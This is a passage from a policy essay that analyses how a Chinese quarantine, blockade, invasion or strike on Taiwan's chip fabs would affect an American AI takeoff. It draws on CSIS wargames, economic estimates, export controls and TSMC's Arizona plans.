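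How much this would slow a takeoff depends on how much research speed depends on compute. Suppose speed rises with the square root of compute, so that a quarter of the chips gives half the speed. A takeoff that would have lasted nine months would take about 11 months with 63% of the compute and about 23 months with 16%. American models lead Chinese ones by months, so a two-month delay would probably leave America ahead, while a delay of more than a year might not. (China would still have to make the same progress on its own, much smaller, stock of chips.)

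These numbers leave out one of the larger effects of an early attack. AI companies train most new models with more compute than the last, so a chip shortage could also postpone the point when AI can do research by itself. An attack before then could delay the start of a takeoff as well as slow it down. The attack would matter even more if the takeoff also needed new hardware.

A late attack could still limit what America did with superintelligence. Parrack argues that as AI improves, compute increasingly serves as manpower, because each additional chip can run more AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. A country with a superintelligent model but no new chips would have to split its existing chips between research and all other uses. However, 34 million H100-equivalents would still run a very large workforce, and the AI might find ways to use the chips more efficiently.

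### How long the installed chips would last

AI chips wear out, but not very quickly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 148 faulty processors and 72 memory failures in 54 days. At that rate, about 9% of the chips would develop a fault each year. Operators can often repair the fault or restart the machine, so the rate of permanent loss is probably lower.

Even if both countries lost 9% of their chips every year, the model's result would barely change. After four years without Taiwan's factories, America would have about 27 million H100-equivalents and China about 6 million, a ratio of 4.3 to 1 instead of 4.8 to 1. The ratio would be lower because China could replace a larger proportion of its broken chips.

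Companies usually replace chips because newer ones do more work for the same electricity and space, not because the old ones have broken or slowed down. As noted earlier, the median leading chip has been used to train frontier models for 3.9 years after its release. If Taiwan's factories stopped, very few newer chips would appear, and American companies would have good reason to keep old ones running for much longer.

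The chips China could still produce would not soon make American ones obsolete either. Huawei aims to make its chips seven times faster over two generations. The Ascend 950 has a seventh of the B300's performance, so meeting that goal would bring Huawei roughly level with the B300, which American companies are already installing in large numbers.

### How long it would take to replace Taiwan

Estimates of recovery time differ mostly because people mean different things by recovery. The industry study that McCallion quoted estimated that replacing all of Taiwan's contract chipmaking, including the chips in phones, cars and household appliances, would take at least three years and $350 billion. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) dismisses as unrealistic a more ambitious goal, an American chip industry that needs nothing from abroad. Replacing only the AI chips should be faster than either.

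Because AI chips use only about 12% of the world's advanced wafers, factories outside Taiwan could in principle make them all. Samsung and Intel already have some suitable factories, and a government could order them to prioritize AI chips. But engineers design a chip for one company's manufacturing process. Moving it to another usually takes a year or more, and the first wafers tend to have many defects.

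Packaging would probably limit chip production too. If half of the advanced packaging capacity that TSMC doesn't own were outside Taiwan, about 15% of the world's total would remain. That would be enough for about 3 million H100-equivalents a year at America's current rate of additions. Packaging plants are simpler than fabs, so companies could probably expand them within a year or two if they could get the equipment.

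New fabs take years to build. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and did not start volume production there until late 2024, even with its supply chain and engineers in Taiwan intact. After a war, some of the people who knew how to run the fabs might be dead or unable to leave the island, and every country would be trying to buy the same machines at once. Estimates that assume normal deliveries and experienced staff are therefore probably too short. But governments in an emergency can skip permits and spend almost without limit, so construction itself may go faster than in peacetime.

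Little relief is likely in the first year. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which US government officials and people from chip-using industries had to respond to the loss of Taiwan's supply. They generally found no good short-term options.

In a plausible recovery, America might add 1 million H100-equivalents in the first year, 3 million in the second, 10 million in the third and 22 million in the fourth. If Chinese output stayed at 1 million a year, America would then have 70 million after four years and China 8 million, a ratio of about 8.8 to 1, which is slightly better for America than today's. If China doubled its output each year, the ratio would be 3.7 to 1. A stoppage would thus hurt America most in the second and third years, and China would gain most from it if a takeoff came then.

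China could try to slow the recovery. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, reports that American chipmakers buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths they need. American companies could eventually find other suppliers for most of these goods, but a missing material can stop a production line even if it is a small part of the budget.

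## Could China blockade, seize or destroy Taiwan's chip industry, and at what cost?

China could interfere with Taiwan's chip factories in several ways, from customs inspections at sea to an invasion. Inspections would leave the factories working, but would succeed only if other governments did not intervene. An invasion or a missile attack would stop production within days, and would probably leave no working factories for China to take over. The most detailed public evidence on how such operations might go comes from wargames by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, which published 24 games of an invasion in 2023 and 26 of a blockade in 2025.

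### A quarantine that lets the chips through

Eyck Freymann argues in *The Real Threat to Taiwan* (2026) that Washington is preparing for the wrong kind of crisis. In his scenario, dozens of Chinese coast guard ships begin "routine customs inspections" of merchant ships approaching Taiwan's main ports, and Chinese aviation officials demand manifests from flights to and from the island. Beijing says it is only enforcing its existing customs law, but it gains control of most of Taiwan's links to the outside world. Freymann said in an interview for The Trans-Pacific View Insight Series that Xi wants to control both TSMC's factories and the island's political future, and would rather coerce Taiwan into giving in than invade.

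China could impose a quarantine like this without reducing chip output. Taiwan's fabs would keep running and supplying customers as long as Beijing let fuel and chemicals in and cargo planes out. Beijing could hold up deliveries to one country or company until it got what it wanted. In principle, it could stop Nvidia's AI chips while letting Apple's phone chips through. *Trade raid* describes chip exports as an obvious target and notes that China could widen or narrow a quarantine as other governments reacted.

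Blockading Taiwan's chip exports would be difficult in practice. Most chips leave Taiwan on civilian aircraft, according to a 2023 article in War on the Rocks, and forcing back a plane is more dangerous than boarding a ship. The article predicted that Taiwan would respond by stopping chip shipments to China, which would hurt China's economy. It is also unclear whether the PLA sees a blockade as part of a gradual economic effort. Chinese military writings on a "joint blockade campaign" do not present it that way, according to CIMSEC, a website on naval affairs.

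*Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes a CSIS wargame of a blockade by inspection alone, in which China's coast guard and maritime militia boarded ships without opening fire and Taiwan's forces stayed in their own waters. Only 13% of the ships got through in 20 weeks, and nobody died. In a second game, Taiwan's coast guard fired on the boarding vessels, but China had so many that it still seized 73% of ships in the first four weeks, down from 89%. In a third, Taiwan used its navy and air force. They destroyed hundreds of Chinese vessels within weeks, and conditions on the island were back to normal by week 14. China would then have had to give up or send in its own navy.

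Experts disagree about how dangerous a quarantine would be. At CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, ranked it the least dangerous of China's options. The Hoover Institution's *Defending Taiwan*, a summary of Freymann's book, calls this kind of crisis the most dangerous scenario. Swift seems to rank the options by how violent they are, while Freymann worries that a quarantine could force Taiwan to give in before Washington decided how to respond.

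### The forced purchase of TSMC

A quarantine could even change who owns the factories. *Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023), a paper for Rice University's Baker Institute, describes a scenario in which China holds live-fire exercises around Taiwan from May 2027. Ships have to stop for Chinese inspection, insurers warn shippers away, and Taiwan's food and fuel run low. Xi personally assures TSMC's customers and suppliers that their shipments, and the coal and gas for the power plants that serve the fabs, are safe.

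After three months, TSMC's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state investors offer to buy 51% of the company, which would cost $153 billion, compared with $357 billion before the crisis. Beijing will protect traffic to the island if TSMC and the Taiwanese government accept, but the exercises may continue if they refuse.

Collins and Erickson consider this unlikely but serious enough to prepare for. They suggest giving Taiwan's government a "golden share" in TSMC, with a veto over any takeover. American courts could also freeze shares sold under military pressure, and American investors hold 41% of the TSMC shares traded in Taipei. These are sensible precautions against a hostile bid, but they would help less in this scenario because the government holding the veto would itself be under siege.

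### How long the fabs could run under a blockade

A blockade goes further than a quarantine and is an act of war. In 21 of its 26 games, CSIS fixed in advance how far each side would escalate and played out 20 weeks. China's four levels of escalation rose from only boarding ships, to using submarines and mines, to open attacks at sea, to a wider war that could include strikes on Taiwan and American bases. The responses ranged from a cautious Taiwan acting alone to American attacks on the Chinese mainland. In the other five games, teams of outside experts decided whether to escalate.

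The fabs' survival depends mainly on electricity, because Taiwan imports 97% of its energy. Its natural gas ran out after about ten days in every game. Without new deliveries, coal would last seven weeks and oil twenty. The raw materials for chips are light enough to fly in, although civilian planes would need special permission to carry some of the hazardous ones. In the CSIS model, chipmakers are protected until electricity production falls to 40% of normal, when they lose 44% of their supply. At 20% of normal, they get 8% of their usual electricity and nearly all production stops.

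CSIS calculated what would happen if nothing reached the island. Chip production would continue for eight weeks and almost stop in the ninth, when the coal ran out. If Taiwan had stored two more weeks of fuel and rationed electricity strictly, chip output would fall by half in week 12, and most of the economy would shut down in week 18. If Taiwan had replaced coal and nuclear power with natural gas and renewables as planned, chip output would fall by half in week 3, and most of the economy would shut down in week 7.

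The nine-week estimate is probably somewhat optimistic. It assumes Taiwan's last nuclear power plant is running, but it closed in May 2025, which removed about 6% of the island's generating capacity. The estimate also assumes the government would keep supplying the fabs while households cut back. Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery, two American analysts quoted by Fox News, warn that a blockade could halve Taiwan's electricity supply within weeks and force its leaders to choose between powering hospitals and chipmakers.

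Some ships got through in most of the games. Four of the results show how much depended on the United States and on Taiwan's power grid:

| China's actions | Opponents | Taiwan's electricity | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan alone | About a third of demand by week 10 | 2,256 Taiwanese and 206 Chinese deaths |
| Open attacks at sea | Taiwan and the US, fighting only near Taiwan | Normal by week 13 | 25 US warships and 206 US fighters; 684 Chinese fighters and 40 submarines |
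| Wider war | Taiwan and the US, fighting only near Taiwan | Zero in week 5, never above 10% afterwards | Two US aircraft carriers, among other ships |
| Wider war | Taiwan, the US and Japan, also in a wider war | Still below normal in week 20 | 20,529 allied and 13,515 Chinese deaths |

In the second game, electricity fell to 35% of normal before recovering, so the fabs would have slowed sharply and later returned to full output. A blockade could keep them shut only if American convoys did not come or if China bombed the grid. Bombing was much less effective when CSIS assumed that Taiwan had hardened its grid so that each bomb did half as much damage and repairs took half as long. In the third game, that assumption raised average electricity production from about 10% of normal to about 75%.

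An airlift could carry out finished chips, but the fabs would soon stop making new ones. CSIS estimated that keeping Taiwan's people at subsistence level would take 860 flights a day and still leave electricity at perhaps 20% of normal, because planes cannot carry useful amounts of natural gas.

In the five games without fixed limits, most teams were reluctant to escalate, but two games still ended in the highest level of violence because small moves meant as signals led to stronger replies. Another ended with China and Japan jointly escorting merchant ships to Taiwan. The outcome of a Chinese blockade meant to slow American AI would therefore be unpredictable. A blockade would also take effect slowly, and if the fabs could run for nine weeks, Washington would have that long to organise convoys.

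### Invasion

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, 2023) describes 24 war games that CSIS ran of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. Teams played military commanders, and rules based on past battles and weapons data decided the result of each move. Most games covered about three weeks of fighting.

Three games used the assumptions CSIS thought most likely. China began with a bombardment that destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force, and then landed troops. American, Japanese and Taiwanese forces sank about 90% of the landing fleet, which left the troops short of supplies. China clearly lost two of the games within ten days. In the third, Chinese troops captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it.

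Both sides still suffered heavy losses. On average, China lost 138 major ships and 161 combat aircraft, and more than 30,000 of its soldiers were stranded on the island. The United States lost two aircraft carriers, 7 to 20 other large warships and 168 to 372 aircraft, most of them destroyed on the ground. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would fail, but at a high cost* gives losses of 3,200 American and 10,000 Chinese troops, which seem to include only the dead.

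CSIS then ran 18 or 19 games (the study gives both numbers) with assumptions more favourable to China, such as a delayed American response or a weaker Taiwanese army. China had no clear victories and three clear defeats, but most of the other games were still undecided after two to five weeks. The United States lost an average of 484 aircraft per game.

CSIS concluded that China would probably fail if Taiwan fought hard, the United States joined in within days, Japan let American forces fight from its bases, and the United States had enough long-range anti-ship missiles. It is far from certain that all four conditions would hold in a real war.

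An invasion would stop Taiwan's fabs almost at once, so who wins hardly matters for the supply of AI chips. In the war games, even a successful defence left Taiwan "without electricity and basic services".

### What the wargames cannot show

CSIS does not present its games as predictions. They assume that Taiwan resists, exclude nuclear weapons and use only public information, and the blockade games had no players from China. CSIS also did not try to determine in the blockade games when Taiwan would surrender or China would give up, although the outcome of a blockade depends on this.

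Some results depend on how well untested weapons work. In the invasion games, a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each has a 70% chance of hitting it, so both miss 9% of the time. Other defences and malfunctions reduce the share of supersonic missiles that hit a ship to about 7%. In real attacks since 1967 on warships that were alert and defended themselves, 27% of the missiles hit. CSIS also tested a 25% hit rate, and thought it would hurt China more because China had more ships exposed to attack.

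Another uncertainty was whether the JASSM-ER, an American cruise missile designed for targets on land, could hit moving ships. CSIS expected the United States to have about 3,650 of them, but only about 450 of the version built to attack ships. The three most likely games assumed that the JASSM-ER had some ability to hit ships, while the games more favourable to China assumed that it had none. The assumption mattered a great deal because American forces used up all their specialised anti-ship missiles in the first week.

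The wargames are better at showing which preparations matter than at giving the odds of victory, and they are even less informative about individual factories. The estimate of the week when chip production stops is based on when power would run short, but a fab could stop earlier if it ran out of a single chemical.

### Why captured fabs would probably not run

If Chinese troops captured TSMC's fabs undamaged, they would still have to restore the power supply, keep the air clean and find people who knew how to run the machines. As McCallion argues, they would also need parts and materials from countries that had just imposed sanctions on China. Collins and Erickson add that a handful of mostly Japanese companies supply the specialty chemicals.

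ASML reportedly assured the Dutch government in 2024 that it could remotely shut down its machines in Taiwan. That would disable the most advanced production lines even if nobody on the island damaged them. TSMC's staff could also disrupt production, and less visibly. Collins and Erickson point out that making people do a job well is harder than stopping them from doing it, and that employees might refuse to work for a Chinese owner or secretly sabotage equipment. Advanced chipmaking requires such precision that workers could ruin much of the output just by not making an effort.

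The fabs would be in much better condition after a forced purchase, with the power still on and most engineers still at work, at least at first. Collins and Erickson think American allies and powerful American companies might well refuse to cut off a Chinese-owned TSMC, because their own economies would suffer too much. McCallion's argument that captured fabs would be worthless depends on these countries no longer supplying them. They probably would stop after a bloody invasion, but that decision would be much harder if Taiwan's government had formally approved a purchase.

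If a forced purchase worked, it would serve China's AI ambitions better than any attack. China would gain the world's best chip factories and could decide how many chips American companies received. But it would work only if Taiwan gave in, the United States stayed out, and thousands of engineers kept working for a government that had just besieged them.

### Destroying the fabs before China captures them

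The "Broken Nest" proposal mentioned earlier appeared in the US Army War College's quarterly journal in 2021. It recommended that the United States and Taiwan plan a "targeted scorched-earth strategy" and threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. The threat was meant to deter an invasion by making Taiwan a burden to its conqueror. Robert O'Brien, a former US national security adviser, later took up the idea and compared it to Britain's sinking of the French fleet in 1940 to keep it from Nazi Germany.

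The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* replies that the threat would not deter Beijing, because its aim is political and it would already have accepted the economic damage if it decided to use force. It adds that the threat would help Chinese propaganda. In 2023, China's foreign minister publicly asked why Washington was preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". Taiwanese people who believed in such a plan might be less willing to fight. The United States also would not need explosives to disable the fabs, because they could not maintain their equipment without American machinery and support.

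The last point is the strongest, because withholding support would achieve most of the Army War College article's goal, and Washington could reverse it if Taiwan recovered the factories. A captured fab might run for a while on stored parts and materials, but the chips it could make in that time would be a small gain for China compared with its losses in the war.

A threat to destroy the fabs cannot deter an attacker who wants to deprive America of chips. It could even make an invasion more attractive, since China could expect Taiwan or the United States to finish destroying the fabs and take some of the blame.

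### What a war would cost

Cancian's study of a blockade collects several estimates of the damage to the world economy, including one by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, and two by Bloomberg. CSIS derived the highest estimate from the RAND study McCallion cited, which considered a severe, year-long war.

| Estimate | What happens | Loss to the world economy in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | China blockades Taiwan without lethal force | $2 trillion, about 2% |
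| Bloomberg | China blockades Taiwan and the US imposes sanctions but does not fight | $5 trillion, about 4% |
| Bloomberg | China attacks, the US fights and its allies join in sanctions | $10 trillion |
| CSIS, based on RAND | Severe war lasting a year | Up to 15% |

For comparison, estimates of the damage from the war in Ukraine since 2022 range from 0.7% to 1.5% of world output, and the Covid-19 pandemic cost about 8.5% through 2022.

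Taiwan would suffer most, followed by China. Bloomberg estimated that Taiwan would lose 12% of its GDP without fighting and 40% in a war. CSIS notes that RAND's estimates for China and the United States, given earlier as 25 to 35% and 5 to 10% of GDP, are about 50% higher than Bloomberg's. That implies Bloomberg's estimates for a war are roughly 17 to 23% of GDP for China and 3 to 7% for the United States. China's GDP was $18.8 trillion in 2024, so a loss of that size would be between $3 trillion and $4.5 trillion.

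These figures are rough and probably too low. Most economic models handle falls in demand better than sudden shortages of parts, and Rhodium calls its estimate a floor. All the estimates also predate much of the AI boom, which has made American companies more dependent on Taiwan. America's loss would probably be larger today, but China would very likely still lose a larger share of its economy than America would.

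### Would bombing only the fabs be cheaper?

A missile attack on the fabs alone would spare China the worst military losses in the CSIS games, because China would not have to risk a landing fleet or keep ships and submarines around Taiwan for months. The attack would take hours, and dust and broken pipes are enough to stop a fab even if the building stands. Of China's options, this would stop chip production fastest and for longest.

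The economic costs would be harder to avoid. China would lose its own supply of Taiwanese chips, and the United States and its allies would very likely impose sanctions. Bloomberg estimates that the world would lose half as much if the United States responded with sanctions alone as it would if the United States fought. If the same ratio held for China, an attack that led only to sanctions would cost it around a tenth of its GDP, or nearly $2 trillion a year.

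China also could not count on the United States staying out. In one of CSIS's war games without fixed limits, China opened with missile strikes that destroyed much of Taiwan's navy and air force. The game ended with Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan and American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland. China's opening strikes were part of a blockade, so an attack on a few factories might provoke a milder response. But an American president who believed China had just tried to cripple American AI might not see the attack as limited.

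Bombing the power grid would be a more flexible way to shut the fabs, because China could stop and let Taiwan repair the grid in return for concessions. The bombing would also leave 23 million people without electricity. Stopping only the planes that carried AI chips would do the least damage to everyone else. However, the United States could send military aircraft to collect the chips, and China would then have to let the aircraft leave or shoot at them.

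Bombing Taiwan's fabs would add the least to China's risk of sanctions and war with the United States if China were already fighting for the island. But the fabs would probably have lost power by then, so bombing them would mainly determine whether they stayed shut for months or years.

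## Do export controls and chip factories in America make war more likely?

The United States is trying to secure its lead in AI by restricting what China can buy and by paying and pressuring chipmakers to build factories in America. Both policies affect how much China would gain by stopping Taiwan's chip factories and how long it could wait before doing so.

### Four years of trade controls

| Date | United States | China |
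|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Stops sales of the best AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | |
| October 2023 | Bans most of the weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | |
| December 2024 | Adds high-bandwidth memory | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to America |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip made for China | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
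| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | |
| October 2025 | | Announces much wider rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends a new rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Suspends the October controls and the 2024 ban |
| January 2026 | Considers sales of the better H200 case by case | |
| October 2026 | | Proposes controls on 23 AI technologies |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese use of overseas data centres | Extends both suspensions into January 2027 |

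American export policy has both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips to almost every country. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, but formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

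China's strongest reply has been to control exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, motors and missiles. China mined 61% of the main ones in 2024 and refined 91%, according to International Energy Agency figures in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The controls it announced in October 2025 added five metals to the seven already on its list and covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. They also required case-by-case review for buyers who make chips at 14 nanometres and below, so Beijing could have used them against TSMC's suppliers without military force.

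Trump and Xi then met in South Korea, and China paused the October controls for a year. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China has since extended the pause by two months, to 10 January 2027. The pause never covered the seven metals controlled since April 2025, which still need a licence for each export.

The October 2026 proposal is mostly meant to keep Chinese technology in China. According to the Chinese magazine 南风窗, it would restrict the core technology of any AI model that took at least 10^26 calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten best. Foreigners could still use such models through apps and online services, and already published models are exempt. The magazine traces the proposal partly to Manus, a Chinese start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta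 for at least $2 billion before Beijing blocked the deal. The rules would make it harder for Chinese companies to leave but would hardly slow American AI.

The American rule of November 2026 closes a gap in the earlier controls, which covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to prevent Chinese companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will provide Chinese customers with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s. Linked data centres count as one, and those already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia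 and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

### The case for keeping China behind

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), one of the fullest arguments for tighter export controls, describes two possible futures. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, cuts off China's access to rented data centres and prevents Chinese companies from distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the other, Washington does none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap AI to much of the world.

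The company prefers the first future because it expects powerful AI to let an authoritarian government watch and repress people without many human enforcers. It also thinks a close race would push companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and it calls an overwhelming American advantage "a powerful deterrent to aggression".

Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, but some of its argument is persuasive. China's armed forces already use commercial AI models, for example to coordinate groups of drones. Beijing has always had political reasons to invade Taiwan, and if AI made its forces much stronger, it might become confident enough to do so. Export controls that slow China's progress in military AI reduce that danger.

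The controls might also give Washington time to develop AI more carefully. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has argued that democracies can slow their own AI development only by the length of their lead. A country two years ahead could spend a year on safety and still lead, which a country three months ahead could not do. Beijing might find this reassuring if America did slow down. But China would have to trust America not to speed up again, because nothing would enforce a promise to go slowly.

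Chip controls would probably not produce a 24-month lead by themselves. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave America with about 11 times China's compute, up from perhaps 8.5 times now. That increase is fairly small, so much of the longer lead would have to come from preventing distillation or from AI speeding up its own development.

### Whether the controls provoke China

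Anthropic's essay does not consider whether China might attack Taiwan to prevent the first future. Bauschard (2026) makes this objection to Amodei in *The Race to What?*, writing that an overwhelming American lead "could look like a closing window" to China. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

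Bauschard also argues that a better model does not by itself make a country stronger, since drones need minerals, factories and trained soldiers. The two arguments are in tension, because if a lead in AI models matters less than Amodei thinks, China has less to fear from it. They are consistent only if Chinese leaders overestimate how much the lead matters, which is possible, since American officials and companies keep telling them it will be decisive.

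Export controls probably reduce the chance that China attacks because it feels strong, but increase the chance that it attacks because it expects to become weak. Chinese leaders do not yet seem to expect a fast takeoff, so the controls probably do little to provoke a war for now. That could change quickly if they came to expect one, and a larger American lead by then would give them more to fear.

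The other objection to the controls is that they leave China with less to lose if Taiwan's factories stop. The November rule adds a little to this effect. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which gave two of China's most important companies a stake in TSMC's output. They will now lose much of that stake, but this loss is small compared with the damage a war would do.

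China has so far responded to trade controls with trade controls of its own. Its rare-earth measures of October 2025 came ten days after the American rule on subsidiaries, and both governments backed down within about a month. Beijing's behaviour in November 2026 was milder. Five days after the American data-centre rule took effect, the press reported that China would keep its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026). Beijing was negotiating a wider trade deal at the time and may have been delaying its response.

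Rare earths also give China a way to hurt the United States without a war. China has already used them to win concessions, which makes an attack on Taiwan less necessary. This advantage should shrink slowly as other countries open mines and refineries. Global Rift quotes a forecast that production of the two main magnet metals outside China will grow more than fourfold between 2024 and 2030 and still fall 36% short.

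### What TSMC is building in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes chips on a 4-nanometre process, including some for Nvidia. The company has finished building the second fab and is installing machines in it. It expects to start producing 3-nanometre chips there in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned, according to a transcript of its October 2026 investor call published by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

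TSMC doesn't publish Arizona's output. In 2022 it said the first two fabs would eventually make more than 600,000 wafers a year combined, which is more than the roughly 400,000 used for all the world's AI chips in 2025. Demand has grown since then, and the Arizona fabs also serve Apple and others. Still, America could make a large share of its own AI dies long before it does the same for chips overall.

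But it could not finish them without Taiwan's packaging plants. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant nearby that it expects to open in early 2028. TSMC said in January 2026 that it was applying for permits for its first packaging plant in the state. If these plants open on time, a small supply of AI chips could bypass Taiwan in 2028. A supply large enough to keep American AI growing seems unlikely before about 2030, which is also the earliest date Powers-Riggs and Bresnick consider plausible.

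TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan. It has made 2-nanometre chips there in large numbers since late 2025 and plans to more than double its capacity for them in 2027. A newer process is due in 2028. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that the company would build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, and five or six abroad. Some of the plants abroad will be in countries other than America, such as Japan, so well under a third of the new plants will be in America.

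Wei also confirmed that TSMC is looking at sites in Texas and discussing whether it could run part of Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. But TSMC expects its foreign fabs to lower its gross profit margin by three to four percentage points in the coming years.

### The trade terms and the targets

Washington has used tariffs to speed up the move. Under a deal announced in January 2026, the United States lowered its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%. Taiwanese companies promised to invest at least $250 billion in America, and Taiwan's government offered another $250 billion in credit guarantees. A Taiwanese company building an American fab may import chips free of any special chip tariff, up to 2.5 times the capacity it is building. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. The deal rewards companies for building in America, but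 it assumes that they will keep shipping many chips from Taiwan.

The political targets are much more ambitious. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in January that the aim was to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to America. Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of all chip manufacturing by the end of his term in 2029, as Hsiao notes for the Council on Foreign Relations. In the Taiwanese forecast mentioned earlier, America has only 16% of the most advanced capacity that year.

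Hsiao doubts that the factories will make much difference before the AI race is decided, because Arizona is short of water and skilled workers. Hsiao is probably right if a takeoff comes before 2029.

### A less useful attack or a closing window

New chip factories in America should make an attack on Taiwan's factories less useful in the long run. But, as Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warned, the new factories could tempt China to attack before they open.

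A closing window for attacking Taiwan matters only if an attack already looks worthwhile to China, or if China is waiting to find out whether it will be. If an attack would do China more harm than good even today, when America depends on Taiwan for almost all its AI chips, China has no reason to hurry.

A simple example shows how the two effects compare. Suppose an attack would cost China 60. If an American takeoff is coming, stopping Taiwan's fabs is worth 90 to China now, and it will still be worth 90 in 2030 if America builds no factories. If America does build them, it will be worth only 50 in 2030. If no takeoff is coming, stopping the fabs is worth nothing. China can attack now, or wait until 2030, when it will know whether a takeoff is coming. (All these numbers are invented.)

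| China's estimate that a takeoff is coming | America builds no factories | America builds factories |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Waits, with a 40% chance of attacking later | Never attacks |
| 80% | Waits, with an 80% chance of attacking later | Attacks now |

If the chance of a takeoff is 40%, China would on average gain 36 and lose 60 by attacking now, so it waits. By 2030 the American factories have made an attack pointless and have prevented a war. If the chance is 80%, attacking now would bring an average net gain of 12. Without the factories, China would still wait, because attacking in 2030 only if a takeoff was coming would be worth 24. With the factories, waiting is worth nothing, so China attacks at once. China switches from waiting to attacking at about 67%, where the expected gain from attacking now equals the loss.

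On these assumptions, American factories make war less likely if Chinese leaders doubt that a takeoff is coming, and more likely if they are already fairly sure. Beijing seems closer to doubt, so the factories probably reduce the risk today. However, the example overstates the value of waiting, because by the time China was certain of a takeoff, an attack on the fabs might come too late to matter. The factories therefore raise or lower the risk of war by less than the example implies.

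China also doesn't face a clear deadline. TSMC first planned to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona in 2026, then delayed it to 2028, and now expects 2027. American dependence on Taiwan will fall gradually as each fab and packaging plant opens, and nobody knows which opening will make an attack pointless. This uncertainty weakens the case for attacking by any particular date. Politicians who promise independence by 2029 make the deadline look firmer than it is.

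### Whether America would still defend Taiwan

Many Taiwanese worry that the United States would have less reason to protect Taiwan's fabs if it had its own. Taiwan's government requires TSMC to keep its newest processes on the island, and in late 2025 officials said the rule keeps TSMC's overseas fabs two generations behind. If Beijing came to believe that American support for Taiwan depended on chips, the Arizona fabs could make an invasion look safer.

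Chips are only one of America's reasons for defending Taiwan, and a recent one, since it sent warships to protect the island long before the AI boom. Depending less on Taiwanese chips could make American support firmer in a crisis. In the quarantine that Freymann describes, Beijing could hold back Nvidia's chips until Washington gave way. A president who could get enough AI chips from Arizona would find it easier to refuse. The Arizona supply matters most in a slow crisis over inspections or shipping, since an invasion would stop Taiwan's fabs whatever America did.

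### Evidence that could separate the effects

No study seems to have tested any of these effects. In principle, researchers could compare China's behaviour before and after changes in American policy. If controls provoke China, its military pressure on Taiwan should grow when Washington tightens them and ease when it loosens them. If the window matters, pressure should grow when TSMC speeds up its American plans.

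The record is too short, and too many other events overlap, to show whether export controls or American chip factories make war more likely. In March 2025 TSMC announced another $100 billion of investment in Arizona, and a month later China held large exercises around Taiwan. That timing fits the window argument, but Taiwan's president had called China a "foreign hostile force" in between, and China's complaints were about him. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the H200. China held even larger exercises three weeks later, shortly after the US had announced an $11 billion arms sale to Taiwan. Both exercises followed political disputes over Taiwan, and the second came just after the US had loosened its chip controls.

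Military exercises are also a poor measure, because China uses them to send political messages. Expensive preparations that send no message would be better evidence. For example, China might start building landing ships faster after TSMC brought forward a factory's opening date, or hoard foreign chips and chipmaking parts well beyond what its companies need. In the United States, researchers could check whether support for defending Taiwan falls in Congress and in opinion polls as chip output in Arizona rises.

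Chinese officials mostly respond to TSMC's move by accusing Taiwan's government of giving away the island's best company to please Washington. This is slightly reassuring, because a government might talk this way if it wanted to embarrass Taipei and expected to take over the factories one day. But the evidence is weak, because a government that feared losing its last chance to stop American AI would have good reason not to say so.

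The next few months will provide another small test. China's two suspensions run out on 10 and 27 January 2027, and existing data centres must get American licences by 17 February. If Beijing objects to the new rule, it will most likely respond by restricting mineral exports again.

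## How likely is a war over Taiwan, and would AI be the cause?

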